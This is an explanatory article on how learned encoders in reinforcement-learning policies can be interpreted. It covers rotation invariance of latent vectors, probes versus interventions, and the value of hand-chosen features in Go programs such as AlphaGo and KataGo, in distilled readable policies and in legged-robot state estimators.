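# Interpretability of learned encoders in reinforcement learning policies

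## What does the encoder in a policy do, and what would it mean to understand it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that controls something such as a robot or a game character, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the rewards. In modern systems, a neural network chooses the actions. When the input is a camera image or a set of sensor readings, the first layers of that network form an encoder, which turns the input into a shorter list of numbers. The remaining layers compute an action from that list. Training determines how the encoder computes the numbers, and no person decides what any of them stands for. Researchers who study the interpretability of encoders try to find out what information the list holds, how much of it affects the agent's behaviour, and whether an agent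 could work from quantities that people can name.

Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard vocabulary. The state is the full situation of the environment at one moment. The observation is the part of it that reaches the agent, and the action is what the agent does next. After each action the environment returns a reward, a single number. The return adds up the rewards from a given moment onward, with later ones counting for less:

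G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. A policy is a function that maps each observation to a probability for each possible action, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its current policy.

Pong, the Atari 2600 table-tennis game, is a convenient example. The agent moves one paddle, the opponent moves the other, and the final score runs from −21 to 21. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) points out that the console's 128 bytes of memory hold the complete state. The agent, however, receives only the screen. One screen shows where the ball is but not where it is going, so most systems feed in the last four screens together.

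Many of the experiments in this field train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, then trains on that batch of experience several times, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering the probability of those that turned out worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set fraction (20 percent, for example) of its value when the batch began, which keeps one batch from ruining the policy. PPO is enough for nearly perfect play in Pong, where the reference code examined in *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) averages 20.59 points out of 21.

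### One Pong frame, described twice

A policy network of this kind is two functions, one inside the other:

a(t) = head(encoder(o(t)))

The encoder maps the observation o(t) to a latent vector, the list of numbers mentioned above, and the head maps the latent vector to the action a(t). The documentation of DI-engine, a software library for reinforcement learning, also uses the terms "encoder" and "head". Some authors call the head a controller.

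*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a network that processes images from an Atari console. The console produces a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. Preprocessing removes the colour, shrinks and crops the image to 84 by 84, and stacks the four latest frames, giving 28,224 numbers. The first convolutional layer slides 16 small filters across this stack in steps of four pixels. Each filter produces a 20-by-20 grid of numbers that record how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. A second convolutional layer slides 32 filters over those grids and produces 32 grids of 9 by 9, or 2,592 numbers. A further layer reduces these to 256, and the last layer produces one number per action.

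For Mnih and colleagues, that last number was an estimate of the return from each action, but a PPO agent needs probabilities. The Pong example in *Atari 2600*, a tutorial for another software library, coax, keeps the same two convolutional layers and attaches a policy head, whose outputs a standard formula converts into probabilities, and a second head for the value function. Pong has six actions, but according to *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019), three of them duplicate the others, so the agent can only move one way, move the other way or stay put.

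The boundary between the encoder and the head is a convention. *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) cuts the network straight after the convolutional layers. In the layout above, that cut gives a latent vector of 2,592 numbers, and a cut one layer later gives 256.

Hausknecht and Stone looked for the screens that most strongly activated each filter in one of their Pong networks. Most filters in the first layer responded to the paddle alone, some in the second to a ball moving in a particular direction, and nearly all in the third to the ball and paddle together, for instance when the paddle deflected the ball. These features are recognisable, but none is a number that could be labelled "ball height".

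A person would describe the same moment with a handful of human-readable features, which are quantities that describe the state and can be explained in words. Choosing these features requires a judgement about what matters in the game, and published lists for Pong differ. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, took six variables from the console's memory: the agent's paddle, the opponent's paddle, the ball's two coordinates and the two scores. *MotionJEPA* (2026), which simulates its own version of the game, adds the ball's horizontal and vertical velocity. *LICORICE* (2024) lists the ball's horizontal position relative to the agent's paddle, the ball's height and velocity, and the paddle's velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but leaves out the opponent.

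End-to-end learning avoids that judgement by training the whole network, from raw observation to action, on reward alone. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes the 2013 Atari work as learning joystick actions directly from pixels, without hand-crafted features. The method beat earlier ones on six of seven games and a human expert on three, and by 2020 a follow-up method had succeeded on 57. Echchahed and Castro report that end-to-end methods need more data and generalise less well as environments grow more complex, which is why much recent work trains the encoder on a separate objective.

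### Why the coordinates have no fixed meaning

The same actions earn the same reward however the latent vector stores the information behind them. For example, suppose the latent vector has two coordinates, ball height and paddle height, with values 5 and 1. The head scores the action "move up" by subtracting paddle height from ball height, which gives 4. Now rotate the vector by 45 degrees. The coordinates become (5 − 1)/√2, about 2.83, and (5 + 1)/√2, about 4.24, so each now combines both heights. If the head is changed to multiply the first new coordinate by √2 and ignore the second, the score is still 4. The score also stays the same for every other pair of heights.

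In general, let z be the latent vector, W the first matrix of weights in the head, and R any rotation, with Rᵀ the rotation that undoes it. Replace z by Rz and W by WRᵀ. Then

(WRᵀ)(Rz) = Wz

and the agent takes the same actions with the same probabilities in every situation. Its expected return is the same too, so reward gives no ground for preferring one set of coordinates to the other. The argument also covers value functions. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) writes the value function as V = Φw, where Φ holds the features of each state and w the weights on them. When people fix Φ in advance and the algorithm learns only w, each weight belongs to a feature with a known meaning. Deep reinforcement learning changes both at once, and a rotation of one can cancel a rotation of the other.

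This argument applies only partly to the many encoders, including the Pong one above, that end with a rectifier, which sets each negative coordinate to zero. Rotating a latent vector can make some coordinates negative, and a rectifier never outputs negative numbers, so these encoders cannot produce every rotated version of their latent vectors. But reordering the coordinates, or multiplying each by a positive number, still leaves behaviour unchanged if the head compensates. There is therefore no reason to expect coordinate 17 in one agent to match coordinate 17 in another.

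An encoder that works well with its own head can fail when joined to another agent's. Ricciardi and colleagues trained PPO agents on the same game from different random starting points, then joined one agent's encoder to another's head. In Pong, the intact agents scored 21, the maximum, while the recombined ones scored −21, the minimum. In CarRacing, a driving game viewed from above, the average score fell from 829 to 175.

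Those failures could come from mismatched coordinates or from encoders that store different information. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) partly separated these explanations in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*. They collected matching frames for two agents, fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) from one agent's latent space to the other's, and inserted it between the first agent's encoder and the second agent's head. In CarRacing, the map raised the recombined agents' score from 175 to 822, so mismatched coordinates caused most of the failure there. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft gently, intact agents scored 221, recombined agents −413, and recombined agents with the map only 19. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that even a slight misalignment is enough to crash the lander,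 but the two encoders may also have learned somewhat different things, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

The most direct test of the rotation itself comes from language models. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated the internal vectors of a trained model, adjusted its weights to compensate, and saw almost no change in its prediction error. They also found that a few coordinates carried far larger values than expected if the choice of coordinates were arbitrary. They mainly suspected Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the effect in a 12-million-parameter model.

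Later results are mixed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine separately trained copies of a small language model and found that their coordinates differed by what looks like a random rotation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that individual neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features out of many. So architecture and training algorithm can make some coordinates special, even when the training objective does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

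To give a coordinate of the encoder's output a particular meaning, the designer has to add something to training that favors that meaning. *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations* (François-Lavet et al., 2019) did this for an encoder that maps a small maze into two dimensions. It added a term to the training objective that encouraged one chosen action to increase the first coordinate, and in the learned map that action lined up with the first coordinate.

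### Decodable, used, enforced

"The policy represents ball height" can mean that ball height can be decoded from the encoder, that the policy uses it, or that the policy can use only the features on a list that includes ball height. People often move from one of these claims to another, but evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

A feature is decodable if a simple function recovers it from the latent vector. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small model that they train afterwards to predict the feature from the network's activations and then test on new frames against a suitable baseline. A rotated feature is still decodable; in the example above, adding the two rotated coordinates and dividing by √2 gives the ball's height of 5. But we learn little about behaviour from knowing that a feature is decodable. Anand and colleagues probed an encoder with random, untrained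 weights, whose output no policy had ever acted on, and got an average F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.51 on the Atari game Breakout, compared with 0.17 for always guessing the most common value.

A policy uses a feature if changing the feature changes the action. In the two-coordinate example, the sum of the heights can be decoded perfectly, but the policy doesn't use it because the head multiplies it by zero. To show that a policy uses the ball's position, we have to intervene: move the ball, or alter the part of the latent vector that represents it, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the action probabilities change. Watching ordinary play isn't enough because the opponent's paddle in Pong tends to follow the ball, so a policy that tracks the paddle looks much like one that tracks the ball, and some trained agents have learned to track the paddle instead. An intervention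 gives evidence only about the situations in which it was tried.

The enforced claim covers everything the policy might use, and no finite set of interventions can establish it, because some feature always remains untested. The evidence has to come from how the network is built. Every path from observation to action must run through the listed features, as in a concept bottleneck, and each feature's value must carry no information beyond that feature. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) similarly defines an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. Enforcement still doesn't show which of the permitted features matter. A Pong policy confined to the seven quantities in *LICORICE* might ignore the paddle's jerk, and finding out would take an intervention.

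Different practical reasons for asking what an encoder does call for different claims about it. Someone debugging an agent wants to know what it uses. Ricciardi and colleagues trained a CarRacing agent on green, red and yellow grass. It averaged 839 on green and 900 on red but could not cope with blue, a dependence on colour that could not be seen from the first two scores. Rudin and colleagues describe the same pattern in other models, which give right answers for wrong reasons and then do badly in practice. They also discuss a self-driving car whose vision system fails and causes a crash that nobody can explain. A safety reviewer who needs assurance that such a car's steering cannot depend on, for example, the colour of roadside buildings needs the enforced claim. An engineer who wants to correct an agent before deployment needs a feature that is easy to find and that the agent uses, so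 that overwriting a wrong ball height changes where the paddle goes.

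## What does a policy gain or lose when people choose its input features?

The simplest way to give a policy human-readable features is to calculate them with ordinary code and feed them to the network, alongside the raw observation or in place of it. Researchers have built superhuman programs for the board game Go both with and without such features, so Go shows how much the features can help.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with a single liberty is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move by filling that point. When play ends, each player scores the points that their stones occupy or surround. The programs discussed here receive the board as a stack of planes, which are 19-by-19 grids of zeros and ones. One plane might mark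 the current player's stones and another the opponent's.

### AlphaGo's 48 planes and AlphaGo Zero's 17

In October 2015 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional player on the full-sized board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) lists the 48 input planes that its policy network read. Three mark the player's stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points. Eight record how many turns ago each stone was played. Another eight record liberties, with one plane for stones with one liberty, one for stones with two, and so on up to eight or more. Three more sets of eight give the number of enemy stones a move would capture, the number of the player's own stones it would expose to capture, and the number of liberties it would leave. Two planes give the outcome of a tactic called a ladder, and one marks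 "sensible" moves, which are legal and do not fill the player's own eyes (enclosed empty points that help keep a group alive). The last two are constant, one all ones and the other all zeros.

Apart from the stones and their ages, everything on this list follows from the position and the rules. Write o for the raw observation and g(o) for the features that people calculate from it. A policy that reads both o and g(o) still computes some function of o, so the added planes make no new policy possible in principle. They can make a good policy easier to learn, or bring it within reach of a smaller network. Replacing o with g(o) is riskier. If two situations have the same features, so that g(o₁) = g(o₂), then

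π(a | g(o₁)) = π(a | g(o₂)) for every action a

where π(a | …) is the probability that the policy gives to action a. When the best moves in the two situations differ, no amount of training can fix the policy.

An earlier Go network had a small gap of this kind. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) marked the points ruled out by "simple ko", which forbids a player from recreating the position left by their previous move. They did not mark those ruled out by the stricter "superko" rules, which forbid recreating any earlier position, because such cases are rare and harder to detect. They also did not give the network the game's history, so it could not work out which moves superko forbids.

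Clark and Storkey had good reasons to withhold the history. They trained the network to predict experts' moves, and experts often play near the previous move. A network that could see recent moves might learn to play near them instead of judging the position, and would then do badly against opponents weaker than experts.

AlphaGo's results give some support to this worry. Its policy network also began by predicting human moves, in games between strong amateurs, before reinforcement learning refined it. Silver and colleagues trained versions of the first-stage network on fewer planes and played each against the full version:

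| Input planes | Human moves predicted | Games won, network alone | Games won, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (stones and a constant) | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| 12 (plus age of each stone) | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| 20 (plus liberties) | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| 48 (all) | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

Adding the history raised prediction accuracy by 7 points, but the network won only 5 more games in 100 when it played without search. Adding liberties did not change accuracy, but the network won 8 more. Adding the remaining 28 planes raised accuracy by 0.7 points and brought 12 more wins. Accuracy at predicting human moves is therefore a poor guide to how much a feature helps in play. The better-known comparison from the same work, 57.0 percent accuracy with all features against 55.7 percent with only the board and history, is harder to interpret than the table because the networks also differed in size,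 with 256 filters per layer in the first and 192 in the second.

In 2017 DeepMind removed nearly all of these features. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, whose input has 17 planes. Eight show the current player's stones at each of the last eight time steps, eight show the opponent's, and one gives the colour to play. The network needs the history because the rules forbid repeated positions, and the colour because White receives bonus points for moving second. AlphaGo Zero also learned without human games, but it still used human knowledge of the rules, the scoring system, the grid layout and the symmetries of the board.

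After 40 days of training, a large version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, by 89 games to 11. Master had the same architecture and learning algorithm, but it used the hand-designed features, started from human games, and evaluated positions partly by playing out fast simulated games. Because of the other two differences, we can't tell from the match whether the features helped or hurt Master. The match does show that a program can become superhuman without hand-designed features, and AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, confirmed this.

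### Why ladders are hard for a convolutional network

A ladder begins when the attacker puts a small group in atari. The defender adds a stone, which gives the group two liberties. The attacker fills one, putting the group back in atari, and the sequence repeats in a zigzag diagonally across the board. If the zigzag reaches the edge, the defender loses every stone in it. If it first meets another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, the group connects to that stone and escapes. So a single stone in the far corner can determine whether starting the ladder is excellent or disastrous.

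A convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters combines each point with its immediate neighbours, so each added layer lets the network use information from one point further away in every direction. Go networks usually group these layers into residual blocks of two, which add their result to their input. A network with one 5-by-5 layer and four such blocks can use information from about 2 + 4 × 2 = 10 points away, but many ladders, which are forced sequences of moves, run further than that. Deeper networks can use information from the whole board, but they still have to learn to trace a ladder through their layers. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

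The most detailed experiments are in *GoNN*, a public log from 2017 and 2018 by the programmer lightvector that led to the program KataGo. When the only task was to identify groups caught in ladders, three or four residual blocks could handle ladders of up to about ten spaces. Near that limit, the network's confidence in a working ladder could fall from over 95 percent to about 70 percent. lightvector then built a block that slanted the board so that its diagonals became columns, and passed information along those columns. With this block, the network recognised ladders well beyond the normal range of its convolutions.

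A network with the same block did not learn about ladders when it was trained to predict human moves. lightvector suspects this is because good players seldom start a ladder that fails or run from one that works, so the training games contain few examples of these mistakes. Training the network to predict ladders as a second task helped with local captures but not with long ladders. Supplying the answer as an input plane worked best, and the network then handled most ladders well.

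### What the features were worth in KataGo

KataGo learns from games against itself, as AlphaGo Zero does, but *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) restored some of the input features that DeepMind had removed. KataGo's network reads 18 planes and 10 numbers that describe the whole game. Half of the planes hold Go-specific calculations. Three mark stones with one, two or three liberties, and three mark stones that a ladder can capture now or could have captured one or two turns ago. One marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. The last two mark each player's "pass-alive" areas, which an algorithm can prove safe even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row. One of the ten numbers is also Go-specific and combines the bonus for moving second with whether the board size is odd or even. The other inputs give the stones, recent moves and rules.

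To measure what each part of KataGo contributed, Wu trained versions with one component removed, for about two days each, and rated them together with the main run in about 147,000 games. With the same amount of compute, the full system reached an Elo rating of 1329 and the version without Go-specific features reached 1168. Under the standard Elo formula, a 161-point gap means the stronger side wins about 72 percent of games. The version without the features needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same rating as the full system. Removing global pooling, a part of the architecture that gives the network summaries of the whole board, had a similar effect, with 1.60 times as much training needed.

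The 1.55 figure reflects slightly more than the loss of the features. The same run dropped two rules that speed up the end of a game, one barring pointless moves in pass-alive areas after several passes and the other slightly favouring a pass when playing on would not change the score. Wu calls both minor. The run also removed all the features at once, so we don't know how much of the loss came from ladders and how much from liberties or pass-alive areas. It lasted only two days, compared with 19 for KataGo's main run. With more training, the gap might have narrowed as the network learned to work out the same quantities itself, or it might have persisted.

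Human-readable features helped even more as things for the network to predict. Besides the winner, KataGo predicts the final score and which player will own each point at the end of the game. For ownership, training adds this penalty:

−w · Σ o(l, p) · log ô(l, p), summed over every point l and both players p

Here o(l, p) is 1 if player p ends up owning point l, 0 if not, and 0.5 if the players share it. The network's prediction of o(l, p) is ô(l, p), and w is a weight that shrinks as the board grows. Without the ownership and score targets, the rating fell to 1139, and training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same level.

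Wu's explanation is that the ownership penalty helps locate the network's mistakes. Suppose a player loses because the network misjudged one corner. The result, a single win or loss, doesn't show where the mistake was. The ownership penalty is large in that corner and small elsewhere, so training corrects the part of the judgement that was wrong. Wu suggests that the same approach should help whenever the outcome is made up of smaller events that the network can predict separately.

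Ownership could not have been an input, because nobody knows it until the game is over. Making it a target also helps interpretability, because the trained network produces a map of expected territory that a person can read. But the map is a separate output from the policy, and KataGo can choose a move without using it.

*Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has since adopted a much stronger network based on transformers. In a standard transformer, each point on the board can draw on every other point within one layer, which removes the distance limit that makes ladders awkward for convolutions. Wu's figure of 1.55 comes from convolutional networks and may not hold for the new design.

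In chess, people are still adding input features. Version 18 of Stockfish, released in 2026, added "Threat Inputs", which mark the pieces that are under threat, and its developers report that they make evaluations more accurate. Stockfish can search over 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware, so its network has to be very fast. Calculating threats in ordinary code may take less computation than running a network large enough to detect them itself.

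### Does a readable policy have to play worse?

A policy with readable inputs can still be hard to follow. KataGo's largest network in these experiments passed its input planes through 20 residual blocks with 256 channels each, and no one could follow that calculation by hand. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) studied policies whose calculations must also be simple.

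The experiment fitted simple policies to copy neural networks that other researchers had already trained. In one method, DAgger, the simple policy plays, the expert network labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and the simple policy is refitted to all the labels collected so far. The simple policies were of four types. A linear policy scores each action with a weighted sum of the features. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to one feature at a time, and an oblique tree applies them to weighted sums of features. The fourth type was a very small neural network. Across several sizes of each type, the experiment produced about 40,000 policies: 35,000 for classic control problems, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

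Kohler and colleagues estimated readability without human subjects. They rewrote every policy as a plain Python program with each operation written out in sequence, then measured how long the program took to choose an action and its size in bytes. They used the time to approximate the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the size to approximate the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measures can rank policies differently. For example, a large tree is long to read but quick to use, because each decision follows only one branch.

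No type of policy gave the best balance of score and readability on every task. A small neural network did best in LunarLander, and a decision tree did best in Pong. In LunarLander, policies could be made more readable up to a point without lowering the score, and in Pong only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can act as regularisation, keeping a policy from fitting chance patterns in its training data. In Seaquest, a submarine game, none of the simple policies reached the score that counted as solving it.

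The number of input features was the best predictor of how readable the policies were. Pong's state has 20 numbers, Seaquest's has 180 and Breakout's has 452, so the full set of features can be hard to take in even when each one has a clear meaning. The Seaquest result is weaker evidence about readable policies in general, because every simple policy learned by copying an expert, and copying may have failed where another training method would have succeeded. Time and bytes are also only stand-ins for human understanding, although their rankings broadly agreed with earlier studies of human users.

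Another advantage of small policies on named features is that people can check them with formal verification. For LunarLander, a program can search for any state in which the craft is close to the ground and the policy would still push it downwards. If the search proves that no such state exists, the guarantee covers every state in the specified range, including those that never came up in testing. Kohler and colleagues found that, for neural networks, such proofs took much less time as the policies became simpler. For a policy that reads pixels, even stating the question would be much harder, because someone would first have to define which screens show a craft close to the ground.

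### From pixels to positions

The Go results don't cover finding objects in camera images, which is a large part of the problem for most encoders. Even AlphaGo Zero's "raw" planes give the exact location of every stone. The Atari policies of Kohler and colleagues also skipped this step, because they took lists of objects as input.

In Pong, a policy can play well from either raw pixels or features that people chose. The PPO agent described earlier plays almost perfectly from the screen alone. A decision tree that takes 20 numbers about the objects as input scores above 14 points, the threshold Kohler and colleagues set for solving the game. But the tree was trained to copy an expert, so its score doesn't measure how much experience an agent would save by learning from object positions from the start.

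To measure that saving, researchers would have to train the same algorithm twice for the same number of steps, once on screens and once on true positions, with everything after the encoder unchanged. They would also have to count the work of obtaining the positions. A simulator provides exact positions with no extra work, but a robot in a kitchen has to estimate where the cup is, and errors in the estimate may make an agent perform worse than it does on true positions.

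### Adding features or replacing the observation

The main arguments for choosing features by hand are that they reduce training and prevent some errors. KataGo's ablation supports the first. A commenter on *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model* supports the second with positions in which Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, failed to detect that a large group was in atari. The commenter concludes that its network had learned rules of thumb that almost always work, rather than a correct general method for counting liberties. KataGo's input planes mark every stone in atari, so its network does not have to learn to count liberties to detect it.

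The main argument against hand-chosen features is that designers leave things out and build in their own beliefs. AlphaGo's input plane for "sensible" moves encoded the conventional advice against filling one's own eyes, and earlier programs had excluded such moves. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule. It found many standard human opening sequences, then came to prefer new ones that professionals had not known. Its approach also needed less redesign for other games than one that relies on features such as a ladder detector, which is useless in chess.

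Much of this disagreement depends on whether the raw observation stays in the input. KataGo keeps it, so if a designer overlooks a useful feature, the network loses some efficiency but no information. Wu's results support adding features under that condition. However, KataGo's moves can depend on any pattern of stones on the board, including patterns nobody has named. Removing the raw observation would limit the policy to the named features, as a safety reviewer might want, but the policy could not use anything missing from the list.

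Keeping both also does not guarantee that the policy uses the readable features. Even with the ladder plane in its input, lightvector's network sometimes failed to capture stones in a working ladder, or kept trying to save stones that could not escape one.

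## Can a policy use human-readable features and a learned latent vector together?

KataGo's extra inputs are exact, because ordinary code can count liberties from the board. Code can't compute the quantities a walking robot most needs as exactly. A small four-legged robot usually has sensors that measure the angle and speed of each joint, and an inertial measurement unit that senses the body's rotation and acceleration. None of them directly measures how fast the body is moving over the ground, how high each foot is, or how slippery the surface is. Adding up the accelerations gives a velocity, but it drifts as errors accumulate. Conventional estimators correct this drift by assuming that certain feet are on the ground and holding still, which is wrong when those feet slip.

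Engineers train most walking policies in a physics simulator, which stores all of these quantities exactly. They are privileged information, which means that the agent's designers can use it during training but the deployed robot cannot. The robot can still infer some of it from its recent past. If a motor pushes a leg and the leg moves less than it should, the cause might be a heavy load or soft ground. A network can therefore learn to estimate what the sensors miss, and its designers have to decide what form the estimate should take. With o for the current sensor readings, the published designs are:

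- latent vector only: a = policy(o, z)
- explicit estimates only: a = policy(o, ŝ)
- explicit velocity and a latent vector: a = policy(o, v̂, z)

Here z is a latent vector, ŝ is a list of estimates with names and units, and v̂ is an estimate of the body's velocity.

### Only a latent vector

*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained a controller for the Unitree A1 robot in two phases. In the first, the simulator supplied 17 numbers about the robot and its surroundings: three for the mass and position of a load, twelve for the strength of each motor, one for friction and one for terrain height. An encoder compressed them into a latent vector z of eight numbers. The policy received z, the robot's previous action and 30 sensor readings. PPO trained the encoder and the policy together on reward alone.

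A real robot cannot supply the 17 numbers, so the second phase trained another network, the adaptation module, to estimate z from the last half-second of readings and actions. Its loss was

‖ẑ − z‖²

where z comes from the encoder and ẑ from the module. While collecting the training data, the simulated robot walked on the module's own estimates. These were poor at first, so the data included stumbles as well as good walking.

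In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5 percent of runs, close to the 76.2 percent it achieved with the true z. Kumar and colleagues also tried a module that estimated the 17 numbers themselves, which would have been much easier to read. It succeeded in only 56.5 percent of runs, compared with 62.4 percent for a policy trained under varied conditions without any estimate of its surroundings. Their explanation is that different causes can have identical effects on the sensors. For example, a heavier load and weaker motors might both make the robot sag. The sensor readings are then not enough to determine which number to change, but this doesn't matter if both cases call for the same action.

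This is a good argument for a latent vector when the named quantities are hard to tell apart. It is weaker for a quantity such as velocity, which shows more clearly in the robot's movements.

The latent vector was partly interpretable. When the robot walked onto oily plastic, two of the eight numbers shifted as it began to slip and stayed shifted while it remained on the slippery surface. These two numbers may indicate slipperiness, but the evidence is a plot of one run, and they may also respond to other things.

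### Only explicit estimates

Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, gave up the latent vector. Their estimator for the Mini Cheetah robot outputs the body's linear velocity, the height of each foot and the probability that each foot is touching the ground. Supervised learning fits these outputs to the simulator's true values s by minimising the mean of

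‖ŝ − s‖²

while PPO trains the policy on the same batches of experience. Because the policy learns from estimates and never from the true values, it can adapt to their errors, for instance by moving more cautiously when slipping feet make them unreliable. Training the policy on true values first and adding the estimator afterwards gave worse results. The typical gap between commanded and actual forward speed rose from 0.111 to 0.136 m/s.

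The policy and the estimator receive the same sensor readings, including a short history of the joints. As with the Go features, then, the estimates contain nothing that the policy could not in principle have worked out for itself. Any benefit comes from the extra training signal. Ji and colleagues measured that benefit in simulation by removing estimates and retraining:

| What the policy receives besides sensor readings | Total reward | Foot-clearance term | Forward-speed error (m/s) |
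|---|---|---|---|
| All explicit estimates | 4.72 | −0.134 | 0.111 |
| All except velocity | 4.56 | −0.143 | not given |
| All except foot height | 4.73 | −0.150 | not given |
| All except contact | 4.71 | −0.138 | not given |
| A latent vector | 4.44 | −0.145 | 0.168 |
| Nothing | 4.46 | −0.157 | 0.173 |

Most of the gain in reward came from velocity. Removing the foot-height estimate left the total reward unchanged and worsened only foot clearance, the penalty for swinging the feet at the wrong height. This penalty has little effect on the total because the formula multiplies the positive rewards by exp(0.2 · n), where n is the sum of the penalties. A change of 0.017 in one penalty therefore moves the total by about 0.3 percent.

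Foot clearance could still matter on rough ground, where a low foot catches on bumps. The full system stayed upright much longer there than the version with a latent vector or the version with no estimates, and Ji and colleagues attribute this to the foot-height estimate. But both of those versions also lacked the velocity estimate, so the test can't separate the effects of the two estimates.

The comparison with the latent vector also needs some caution. Ji and colleagues built that version themselves, following the RMA design. Its encoder received the true velocity, foot height and contacts instead of the load, motor strengths and friction that Kumar and colleagues had used. Ji and colleagues tried latent vectors of 8, 11 and 20 numbers and reported the best, 11, but a version tuned by RMA's original designers might have done better. They also ran the latent version only in simulation.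 On the real robot they compared the explicit estimates with no estimates, and the advantage was smaller. After a sudden command to walk forward on normal ground, the speed error was 0.239 m/s with the estimates and 0.264 m/s without.

### A named velocity beside a latent vector

Nahrendra, Yu and Myung (2023), in *DreamWaQ*, combined the two approaches. One encoder reads the last few observations and produces both a velocity estimate v̂ and a latent vector z. Its loss is

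‖v̂ − v‖² + ‖ô(t+1) − o(t+1)‖² + β · KL(q(z) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term compares the estimated velocity with the simulator's. The second measures how well a decoder predicts the next sensor readings, which encourages z to encode information useful for that prediction, such as the slope of the ground. The third measures how far the distribution of z is from a standard normal distribution, and β sets this term's weight. None of the terms refers explicitly to friction or terrain. Only the value function, which the robot does not need after training, receives the true height of the surrounding ground and the forces pushing the robot.

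Nahrendra and colleagues made one of the few comparisons of all three designs, using the same network architecture and rewards for each. They gave simulated robots random walking commands for 30 minutes and recorded how much of that time the robots survived. They also pushed the robots until they fell.

| Design | Survival | Largest push withstood (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20.5% | 0.51 |
| Latent vector only | 82.4% | 0.71 |
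| Explicit estimates only | 80.9% | 0.87 |
| Both | 90.7% | 1.02 |
| Both, with adaptive training | 95.2% | 1.12 |

With adaptive training, the policy seldom trains on the estimator's output while rewards vary widely between simulated robots, and does so more often as the rewards become more similar. Even without adaptive training, combining human-readable features with a latent vector worked better than using either alone.

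The latent-only and explicit-only designs survived about equally well here, whereas Ji and colleagues found a clear advantage for explicit estimates. Terrain may explain the difference. Ji and colleagues trained the policies they compared on relatively flat ground, where a policy mostly needs to know its velocity. DreamWaQ's training included stairs and rough slopes, and the explicit-only version's reward fell sharply once the terrain became hard.

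The latent vector also seems to have improved the readable estimate. When a simulated robot stumbled on stairs, the explicit-only estimator made large errors in estimating the robot's velocity, and DreamWaQ's did not. Nahrendra and colleagues suggest that also having to predict the next readings teaches the encoder about the terrain, which helps it estimate velocity during a stumble.

Long, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Internal Model*, kept the explicit velocity but trained the latent vector differently. Regression fits a network to exact target values, and they objected to using it for properties as uncertain as friction or terrain. Designers randomise these properties heavily in simulation, so a network that has to match them exactly may fit the noise. Their encoder learns velocity by regression and a further 16 numbers by contrastive learning, which only requires the network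 to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. A matching pair is a stretch of the robot's history and the observation that followed it. Training pulls the latent vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of other pairs apart, so z comes to describe how the robot is responding to the ground.

On real robots, this controller climbed a short flight of stairs in all 20 trials, compared with 60 percent for RMA. On a mixed terrain that neither had trained on, it succeeded in 85 percent of trials, compared with 45 percent for RMA. But the two systems differ in their training procedure and latent vectors as well as in the explicit velocity, so the results don't show how much this readable feature contributed.

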